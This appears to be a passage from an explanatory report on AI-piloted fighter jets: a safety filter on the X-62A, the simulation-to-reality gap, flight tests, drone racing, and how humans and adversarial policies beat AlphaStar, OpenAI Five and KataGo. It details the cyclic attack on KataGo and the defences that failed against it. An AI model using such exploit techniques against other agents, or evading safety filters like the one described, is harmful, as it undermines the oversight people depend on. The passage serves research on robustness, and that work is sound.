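The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h is now the smallest predicted margin and β is a positive number that the engineers choose. Suppose β is 0.005 per foot. At a margin of 1,000 feet, λ is less than 0.01 and the pilot hardly notices the filter. At a margin of 100 feet, λ is 0.61. If the pilot then pushes for 0 g while the backup manoeuvre requires 5 g, the aircraft pulls about 3 g. At a margin of zero, the backup manoeuvre has complete control.

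### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that AI agents had already flown in dogfights. A human pilot flew all 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which could keep the aircraft away from a floor, a ceiling or the edge of its permitted airspace.

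In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In another, the pilot flew at a map boundary and kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds, but Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. In a ten-minute test with a boundary, a floor and a g limit, the pilot repeatedly tried to break them.

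Singletary and colleagues report success in every test, which slightly overstates the results. The aircraft exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because Guardrails limited only the commanded g, which the aircraft briefly overshot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor, and Guardrails sometimes stepped in earlier than necessary. These problems are minor at 18,700 feet, but they show that a mathematical guarantee holds only to the extent that the aircraft behaves like the model, which here treated it as a single point and ignored the wind.

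Guardrails could supervise an AI agent in the same way, since it needs only the agent's commands, not an explanation of them. That would be a major advantage over a penalty, because engineers could enforce a limit without predicting everything a neural network might do. But the flights tested neither supervision of an AI agent nor the 500-foot separation rule. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work.

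Separation is harder to enforce because the other pilot may manoeuvre unexpectedly. Enforcing it would also rule out Falco's favourite tactic. To stay 500 feet from an opponent that flies straight on, a jet closing at 1,760 feet per second has to start its 7 g turn about 3,700 feet away. The trials' scoring began at 3,000 feet, so a filter that reliably kept that separation would have to turn the agent away before it could score a hit.

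Switching such a filter on only after training could leave the agent with a plan it can't carry out. It would probably be better to train the agent with the filter on, so that it learns other ways to win. An air force could still switch the filter off in a war, but the agent would then have no more practice at head-on gun shots than a human pilot has.

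## Do agents trained in simulation work in real aircraft?

AI agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through a dogfight. They first did so in December 2022 against simulated opponents, and in September 2023 they fought a crewed F-16 without the safety pilots having to take over. It is much harder to say how well they fight, because officials have kept the score secret and the agents were given their opponent's position instead of having to find it.

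Bill Gray of the US Air Force Test Pilot School said in the Los Angeles Times article *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader for a historic* (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until an agent flies.

### How a simulator can mislead an agent

Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. An agent keeps more of what it learned when it moves to a real jet if the simulator closely matches that jet and its equipment, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). Even a good simulator has several kinds of error.

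The simulator's model of the aircraft may be slightly wrong. Suppose it overstates the lift of the wings by 2 percent. In a 7 g turn at 200 metres per second, the simulated aircraft turns at 19.5 degrees per second, but the real one turns at only about 19.1. After two and a half seconds, the real aircraft's nose is 1 degree behind the simulated one's, which was the largest aiming error that still counted as a hit in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The agent can detect the error and pull harder, unless it was already turning as hard as the wings allow.

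Delay causes a different problem. A real aircraft needs time to measure its situation, pass the data to the agent and move its controls. Suppose the nose is 2 degrees off target and the agent corrects its aim once per step. With no delay, the best policy is to correct the whole error at once. The table shows the same policy working with measurements that are one step old.

| Step | No delay, full correction | One-step delay, full correction | One-step delay, half correction |
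|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the delay, the agent keeps correcting errors it has already fixed, so the nose swings from side to side forever. If the agent corrects only half the error each time, the swings die out. But training without a delay would not favor this gentler policy, because it performs worse in that simulator.

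Sensor noise can also ruin a policy that learned from exact numbers. Suppose an agent calculates its opponent's speed from two position readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart. If each reading can be off by up to 1 metre, the calculated speed can be off by up to 100 metres per second. Taking the readings a second apart reduces the largest error to 2 metres per second, but gives the agent only the average speed over that second, during which the opponent may have turned by 20 degrees.

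### When a tiny error changes the winner

Errors like these can compound. A small difference in one action puts the aircraft in a slightly different position, which leads the agent to choose a slightly different action, and so on. Lockheed's engineers saw this happen even in simulation, where differences of about one part in a million between graphics processors sometimes reversed the result of a fight. If such a difference doubled every second, it would grow about a millionfold in the first 20 seconds of a fight that could last 300 seconds.

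Pope and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two. An output of 0.123456 on one processor and 0.123457 on another both become 0.12, so the two aircraft usually stay on the same path. This cannot work for a real aircraft, because a one-knot error in an airspeed reading is far too large to round away.

Because such small differences can change the winner, engineers need to check a simulator by comparing win rates over many fights, not by replaying one fight and seeing whether the same side wins. Real fights are expensive, and even 100 of them would give only a rough estimate. If an agent won half of them, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent.

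### How engineers narrow the gap

The F-16's flight computer makes it easier for agents trained in simulation to fly the real aircraft. The F-16 is unstable by design, and the computer constantly adjusts its control surfaces to keep it flying. The test pilot Gregory Search explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a pilot's stick movements are requests to this computer. Agents in DARPA's flight programme also controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, and left the control surfaces to the computer. If the air is a little thinner than in the simulator, the computer moves the surfaces further to produce the roll the agent requested. An agent with direct control of the surfaces would have to deal with every such difference itself, and Search thinks it would probably fail.

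Domain randomisation prepares an agent for the remaining errors by changing the simulator from one practice fight to the next. One fight might have 5 percent too much drag and a delay of 60 milliseconds, and the next might have 3 percent too little drag and a delay of 20. If ξ stands for all these settings and J(π, ξ) is the average reward that policy π earns under them, training looks for the policy that maximises

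average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

The agent can no longer rely on any one version of the aircraft. OpenAI used the same idea in Dota 2 when it randomised the health of the monster Roshan, but did so to encourage exploration.

Randomisation works only if the real aircraft falls within the range of the simulated ones, and engineers can't vary an effect they forgot to include. If the range is too wide, an agent that has to allow for a very weak engine may give up manoeuvres that the real engine could support. Pope and colleagues did not randomise their simulator for the 2020 contest. They listed doing so, along with giving the agent incomplete and estimated information, as the first step towards real aircraft.

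Engineers can also correct the simulator using flight data. If the simulated jet loses 8 knots per second in a hard turn and the real one loses 10, they can increase the simulated drag until the two agree, and then continue training. But this corrects the simulator only for conditions in which somebody has flown. An agent trained by trial and error may find its best results outside those conditions, where the simulator may still be badly wrong.

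Before any flight in DARPA's programme, teams tested their agents in a simulator, then with real aircraft hardware connected to a simulator, which can reveal delays that don't occur in software alone. According to Search, this could take years, although a team from the Air Force and MIT got an agent into the air within six months. Teams then repeatedly flew, corrected and retrained their agents. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that its engineers could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

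### The first flights

DARPA originally planned to start with small-scale aircraft before moving to full-size jets. In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the simulated contest, expected dogfights between small-scale aircraft later that year, followed by AI-piloted L-39 jet trainers in late 2023 and 2024. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the agency skipped the small aircraft because a better test aircraft had become available, and that skipping them saved a year or more.

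That aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time, so engineers could test an unproven agent without losing a jet whenever it made a mistake.

Agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights from 1 to 16 December 2022. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme fought dogfights. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory mostly did basic flying and navigation, with some long-range fights. The flights tested whether the agents could control a real jet, but all the opponents were simulated, so the agents could still be given exact information about what the enemy was doing.

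DARPA flew agents from four teams: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the teams had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say how large the differences were, though their size would be the best measure of the reality gap.

The ACE agents learned largely by reinforcement learning. Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that they had taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, in which they were rewarded for doing the right thing. But they may not have learned everything this way. Shield AI, which had bought the winner of the 2020 contest, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate". The long-range agents are harder to classify because the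 laboratory calls them "AI-driven" without naming a training method.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the ACE team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. A trained policy is stored as a list of numbers, so many of the changed lines were probably in the software around it, such as the code that connected it to the jet or enforced safety limits.

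Getting the agents to respect the aircraft's limits took a great deal of work. Hefron said that the early simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane", so the agents that won in them could attempt manoeuvres that would have overloaded a real aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team also trained and tested the agents on avoiding collisions, obeying training rules and firing only when the way was clear. The agents that flew in 2023 therefore had to follow stricter rules than the ones that beat human pilots in 2020.

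In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by AI agents, spent two weeks fighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the AI started some fights at a disadvantage. The two pilots aboard the X-62A switched between agents during flights but never had to take over. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) adds that engineers sometimes loaded new software while the jet waited to take off.

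The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler. This was almost certainly their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles per hour, although Defense News describes it as the speed of the jets themselves. A jet flying at 1,200 miles per hour and pulling 7 g would need a circle more than 8 kilometres wide, which would make a close turning fight impossible.

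At that closing speed, two jets 2,000 feet apart and pointing straight at each other would collide in 1.1 seconds. That leaves little time to correct a mistake, so the flights are good evidence that an agent can control a real jet close to another aircraft. But 2,000 feet is four times the minimum distance in ordinary practice fights, and in the 2020 contest an agent making a perfect head-on pass did almost 85 percent of its damage within 2,000 feet. We therefore can't tell from the 2023 flights whether the head-on attacks Falco favoured would work in a real aircraft.

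The agent also had important help that an enemy would not give it. Search explains that the other aircraft sent the agent all the necessary data about itself, so the agent did not use sensors to find its opponent. This data might amount to fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits every second. Venable's complaint about the 2020 contest, that the agent knew things it could not know in a real fight, therefore still applied to the dogfights in real aircraft.

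### Who won?

By late 2026, neither DARPA nor the Air Force had published the number of wins and losses. In April 2024, officials cited "national security reasons" for withholding them. Hefron also argued that asking who won missed the purpose of the flights, which was to show that such agents could be tested safely. That is a fair description of the programme's goal, but the win-loss record would still have been useful.

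Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, came closest to giving one. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant the September flights or simulations. He credited the AI's ability to react in a microsecond, when the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second, but in a turning fight that head start is worth only a few degrees of turn.

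Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he describes 10 or 12 fights between three versions of the agent and a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. "It was roughly an even fight," he said, and he thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. An Associated Press report of the same flight, published in the Los Angeles Times, said some versions were already beating human pilots.

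These statements don't necessarily conflict, since some agents may have been much better than others. But Kendall strongly supported the technology, and a dozen fights split among three agents would be a small sample even if the score had been published.

If "roughly even" is right, the agents did worse in the air than in the simulator. Banger, the pilot who lost 5-0 in 2020, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, so the two human pilots had similar experience. The reality gap may be one cause, but the later agents also had to respect safety limits, and the later pilot could look out of a real cockpit instead of wearing a low-resolution headset. Kendall also describes fights in which short-range missiles counted as well as guns. To measure the effect of the reality gap, DARPA would need to fly the same agent against the same pilot, under the same rules, in both the simulator and the air.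 It has not published such a comparison.

Officials also have not said how many fights took place in September 2023, how many started with the agent at a disadvantage, what counted as a win, or how much practice the human pilots had against the agents. A pilot who knew an agent's habits might do much better than one who was fighting it for the first time.

### Missiles and a real sensor

The X-62A made about two dozen more dogfighting flights between September 2023 and May 2024. In September 2024 it carried Guardrails, the safety filter described earlier, with a human at the controls. Its next reported AI tests were a more direct check of whether training in simulation carried over to the real aircraft.

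In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed on Have Remy, a project in which agents learned to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed trained dozens of agents in simplified simulators with randomised conditions, then tested the best in increasingly realistic ones. At least five then flew in about half a dozen flights that autumn, trying to evade simulated missiles. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real aircraft would fall within "all the domain randomizations you've done in training".

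The agents mostly flew as the team expected, for example by rolling the jet upside down and pulling, or by weaving from side to side. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. The manoeuvre may have been clever or a mistake, and one flight isn't enough to tell which. An agent feels no discomfort, so nothing discourages it from such a manoeuvre unless its training includes a penalty.

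Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* calls the result "robust sim-to-real transfer" after more than 100 test points, and the participants agreed that the method had worked. They were not trying to measure how often the agents escaped, because some missiles were impossible to avoid, so "robust" is a judgment about whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation. Lockheed's engineers could recreate the agents' in-flight behaviour in their simulator and test a correction within hours.

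In 2026 an agent on the X-62A used a real sensor to find a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The sensor was an infrared search-and-track system, which detects the heat of other aircraft (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The target was a T-38 jet trainer with a pilot aboard (Bailey, *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts*, 2026).

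This was an advance on the dogfights of 2023. A single infrared sensor measures direction well but does not directly measure distance, and Search warns that it can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. The agent had to fly with whatever data the system could provide. But an intercept only requires the agent to reach a good position for an attack. This is a much easier test than a dogfight, in which the opponent is also trying to reach a good position and may be hiding from the sensor or jamming it.

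### From one test aircraft to a fleet

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, and an agent that works in it might not work in an ordinary fighter. The Air Force has therefore modified a group of standard F-16s in a programme called VENOM. The modification kit can move the throttle and the flight controls, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the kit also connects to the jet's sensors and leaves the jet's core software unchanged.

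According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, first to check that they were safe. An AI agent flew one in July, with a pilot aboard to monitor it. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes how the agents had practised in simulated fights since 2024, first one-on-one and later two against two.

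Neither announcement of the July flights gives the agent's training method or reports a dogfight. The flights are evidence that an AI can control a standard F-16, and the X-62A could not provide that evidence. VENOM could eventually provide more valuable evidence, because several jets can fly far more often than one. Testing the same agent on different jets would also show whether it had learned to fly F-16s in general or only the quirks of a particular one.

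Dogfights between AI and human pilots are now a normal part of testing. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI systems as "routinely" flying mock dogfights. An AI agent flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in 2025, a year after the X-62A's operators believed that no other country had a comparable aircraft.

Having a safety pilot aboard still limits what these flights can prove, because engineers can accept more risk with a pilot there, even one who never takes over. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew machine-learning agents for three hours on the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes several layers of safety software that provided protection in place of a safety pilot. But Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot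 School, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no established way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning (*In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*). Without one, each test needs its own safety case, and an air force would struggle to put such agents into everyday service.

### Drone racing, where the scores are public

Unlike the fighter tests, drone racing offers a physical contest between AI and human champions with published results. Pilots fly small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. The drones can exceed 100 kilometres per hour, and a small error at a gate can end the race.

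*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an AI system from the University of Zurich. Swift trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then raced three human champions on a real course with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human.

The win count alone is weak evidence that Swift was better, since Swift would win at least that many races about one time in five if the racers were equally good. Swift also set the fastest time, which is further evidence. Either way, a system trained in simulation was at least competitive with the best humans in real-world races, and the score is public.

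To deal with the reality gap, Swift's designers flew the drone a few times, recorded how its motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions, and built models of those differences. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The X-62A's engineers describe the same kind of correction, but Kaufmann and colleagues published their method in enough detail for others to examine.

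Swift relied on its own camera and motion sensors during races, without being given exact positions. It reacted faster than the human pilots, in about 40 milliseconds compared with about 220, and its sensors measured acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. But its camera delivered 30 images per second, compared with 120 for the pilots' video.

Later races were held outside the laboratory. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat human champions in a knockout contest. It used a single forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors. In January 2026, a human champion narrowly won the return contest in Abu Dhabi. AI drones can therefore compete with the best human pilots under race conditions.

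These races are the clearest public evidence that a policy can learn in simulation, cope with real sensors and delays, and match human experts at high speed. But they don't show how well an agent would perform in a fighter. Search warns that conclusions from small-drone simulations would probably not hold for high-performance aircraft, because the two differ in speed and manoeuvrability. Engineers can also fly a racing drone many times a day and replace it cheaply after a crash.

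A race is also a much simpler contest than a dogfight. The gates don't move, and Swift had trained on the exact course it would race. It flew as fast as it could regardless of its opponent, whereas the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. In a dogfight, the target moves to spoil the attack, so an agent that ignored its opponent would quickly lose.

Swift lost ten of its 25 races, four after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. A racing team might accept eight crashes in 25 races in exchange for speed, but an air force could not accept anything close to that rate in training, even if the agent won most of its fights.

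## How have people beaten superhuman game agents?

An agent can beat the best players in the world and still lose to a much weaker opponent who has found a situation it handles badly. People have beaten agents this way in StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go, and chess players did the same to computers for decades. An air force fighting AI pilots would look for similar weaknesses, so it matters how players found theirs and how well developers fixed them.

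### StarCraft: one distraction, repeated

Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost all five games against AlphaStar in December 2018, but he won a live rematch on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar was marching a large army toward his base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's. They could do only minor damage, but AlphaStar marched its entire army home. Komincz flew his units away as the army arrived, waited for it to set off again, then brought them back. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, AlphaStar kept responding the same way until Komincz had built an army big enough to win.

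AlphaStar could have ignored the raids, left a few units at home, or built one or two flying units to chase the raiders off. Its army was also mostly one type of unit, the Stalker. Komincz discovered this by scouting and built a powerful force of Immortals to beat it, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*.

The version of AlphaStar that lost had been trained only briefly and had to move a camera. Korzekwa considers three explanations for its defeat: trouble with the camera, too little training, or flaws that earlier versions shared but nobody had yet exploited. He thinks the first two mattered most. But AlphaStar made similar mistakes when it played on the public ranking system later that year. It trapped its units in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and stuck with tactics that were failing. Korzekwa could not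 tell whether more training would have fixed these mistakes.

DeepMind had tried to avoid such weaknesses. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) quotes David Silver, one of the project's leaders, saying that the five agents for the December matches were the "least exploitable" in the training league. But this measured only how well other agents in the league could exploit them. If none of those agents ever raided a base with two units and flew away, the measure would miss a weakness to that tactic.

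DeepMind used a different agent in each game, so Komincz had never played the one he beat. He found and exploited its weakness within that game. AlphaStar's network could store information about earlier events in the game, but its policy did not change, and its training had not taught it to treat the fourth raid differently from the first.

### Dota: bad heroes and a locked opponent

OpenAI Five's first defeat by a strong human team came after the audience chose its heroes. In August 2018 it won two games against five highly ranked players, four of whom had played professionally. Before a game of Dota, each team selects its heroes, and some combinations work much better than others. For the third game OpenAI let the audience select the agent's heroes, and they deliberately chose a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent's network predicted a 95 percent chance of winning the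 first game, 76 percent for the second and 2.9 percent for the third. The agent lost the third game after almost 36 minutes.

Paul Scharre writes in War on the Rocks that the agent kept using its familiar tactics even though they did not suit the new heroes. This is better evidence of hidden weaknesses than the defeat itself, because a bad combination of heroes would handicap any team.

Later that month, the agent lost two matches at The International. The first lasted 51 minutes, and OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the loss to "high-level strategic pushes" by the human players. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* reports that the agent's five heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, although the map is so large that a team often needs to be in several places at once.

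OpenAI Five was much stronger by the time it played the public for four days in April 2019. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one agent and wanted to find out whether they could beat the new one too. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its games, but results differed widely between opponents. Berner and colleagues report that only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any games, taking 42 between them. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took 459 games for anyone to win. One team then won ten games in a row.

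That team had found a method. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how it worked:

- The players spread out and attacked along separate paths, a tactic called split-pushing, and they avoided the big team fights at which the agent excelled.
- They killed the agent's "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base, before these could arrive. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent struggled to destroy the team's base.
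- They used invisibility, which the agent handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the building that decides the game, they destroyed it before the agent came back to defend it.

A team with a 1 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts, and a team with an even chance would do so about once in 1,000. This team won ten in a row, so it was almost certainly the favourite against an agent that had just beaten the world champions.

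Players also used Reddit and Discord to share what they learned. OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning. "The bots are locked," the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström said in Vice's *We Will Win*. "They are not learning, but we humans are." A weakness that one team found was therefore still there for teams that played later.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game bots suffer from, and that this made OpenAI more confident that future systems could be made robust. He was right that beating the agent still took skill. He also pointed out that some of its weaknesses came from the few parts OpenAI had scripted by hand, which training could not change. But four days of human play could not show what weaknesses a program trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five would have found.

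### Go: training a program to find the weakness

Researchers ran that kind of test in Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo with an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular agent, often with play that would fail against other opponents. Earlier research had used such policies against simulated humanoid robots, but those robots were worse than humans at their task, so perhaps only weak agents were vulnerable.

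The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Like AlphaZero, the adversary searched ahead before each move. An agent in self-play predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's network instead.

Suppose a good player would punish one of the adversary's bad moves by playing at point B. If KataGo's network gives only a 5 percent probability to B and 90 percent to a harmless move at C, the adversary's search will mostly examine what happens after C, so it can find that the bad move works against KataGo.

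To train the adversary, the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights. A beginner would lose every game against the full program, so the adversary first played an old version from partway through KataGo's training, which it had a chance of beating. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a newer version, and later to versions that searched further ahead.

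The first successful adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game finishes when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo's network to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using only 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

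The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. It exposed a much more serious problem than the first weakness, which could be dismissed as a technicality about scoring.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. A human player would see the danger and could prevent it. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, and often changes its prediction only one move before the capture. OpenAI Five, by contrast, correctly predicted that it would probably lose with the heroes the audience chose for it.

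Wang and colleagues measured how often the attack worked when KataGo searched further ahead. With 4,096 search tries per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games. With 10 million tries, which would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the adversary's win rate fell, but only to 72 percent (36 of 50 games).

The adversary needed about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo, equivalent to six years on a single graphics processor. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily.

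The attack also worked without access to the target program. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played in training. Those rates are low, but any wins are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would hardly ever lose.

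Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Since three years of public use had not revealed it, four days of public Dota games seem like weak evidence of robustness. After the adversary demonstrated the attack, people could copy it, and other players soon used cyclic attacks to beat several more top programs.

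### Defences that still failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

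*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The table combines its results with those of Wang and colleagues. In every row except the first two, the researchers trained the adversary further after the defence was in place.

| Program under attack | Defence | Search tries per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
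| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

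Practising from known cyclic positions taught KataGo to handle those positions but not all cyclic attacks. A newly trained adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This "gift attack" won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 tries per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

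For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42 percent of games. A separate adversary, trained outside this process with less than 5 percent of the final KataGo's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 tries per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder but did not make the program safe. To a person, the new attacks look almost the same as the old ones and are about equally easy to stop. KataGo's network apparently learned each variation separately rather than the general idea that a ring can be captured.

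The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. It processes the board in small overlapping patches, which Wu had suggested might make a large ring hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program with a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. After further training, the adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. Without that training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent at a lower search setting.

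Wang and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A copy of KataGo that wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe will not attack it, so the other copy never loses by building one. Both can keep improving at everything else while making the same mistake. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it by training an equally strong program in another way. They suggest that training with a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might be more robust.

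KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack with relatively little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so faster ways of finding them could lead to much better defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible approach, called MADRID, which searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training a new opponent. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

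### Chess: a weakness that mostly went away

Chess players found weaknesses by understanding how the programs worked. Older programs searched only a certain number of moves ahead and scored positions largely by counting pieces, so they often missed plans that took more moves to succeed.

Players therefore aimed for closed positions, in which the two sides' pawns block each other and the other pieces have little room to move. Few captures are possible in these positions, so searching through captures and threats achieves little. A strong human can see that an attack on one side of the board will eventually break through, even if it takes 20 moves to prepare. Players also used unusual openings so that the program could not rely on its stored library of opening moves.

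These methods did not always work. Garry Kasparov opened one of his 1997 games against Deep Blue by moving a pawn one square, but he drew that game and lost the match. He had more success in 2003 against X3D Fritz, which ran on much more ordinary hardware. In their third game, he locked the pawns and slowly advanced on one side while Fritz moved its pieces back and forth without a useful plan. Kasparov won the game, and the match ended in a tie.

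In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the best chess programs, in a fast online game that lasted 271 moves. He blocked the position and gave up valuable pieces, so Rybka rated itself well ahead. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid a draw in a game that it rated as winning, Rybka eventually pushed a pawn, which opened the position and let Nakamura break through.

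Modern programs search much further ahead, so they now find many plans that were once too long for them to detect. They also evaluate positions better. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a neural network, trained on an enormous number of positions, that gives more accurate scores to slow advantages such as extra space or a badly placed piece. A human also has to close the position before losing, and a modern program will usually win material or open the board first.

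Some of this weakness remains. A program may still calculate a large advantage in a fortress, a blocked position where the stronger side cannot make progress. But a fortress normally gives the human a draw at best, and is very difficult to reach against a top program.

More search helped chess programs much more than it helped KataGo. One likely reason is that KataGo's network also guides its search. If the network gives a low probability to the moves that attack the ring, the search rarely examines them and may not find the danger until it is too late. Traditional chess programs examine a much wider range of moves. Chess programmers also had decades to work on a well-known problem. Their success shows that developers can largely remove a known weakness, but it does not rule out others that only a trained adversary would find.

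### Why a high win rate can hide a weakness

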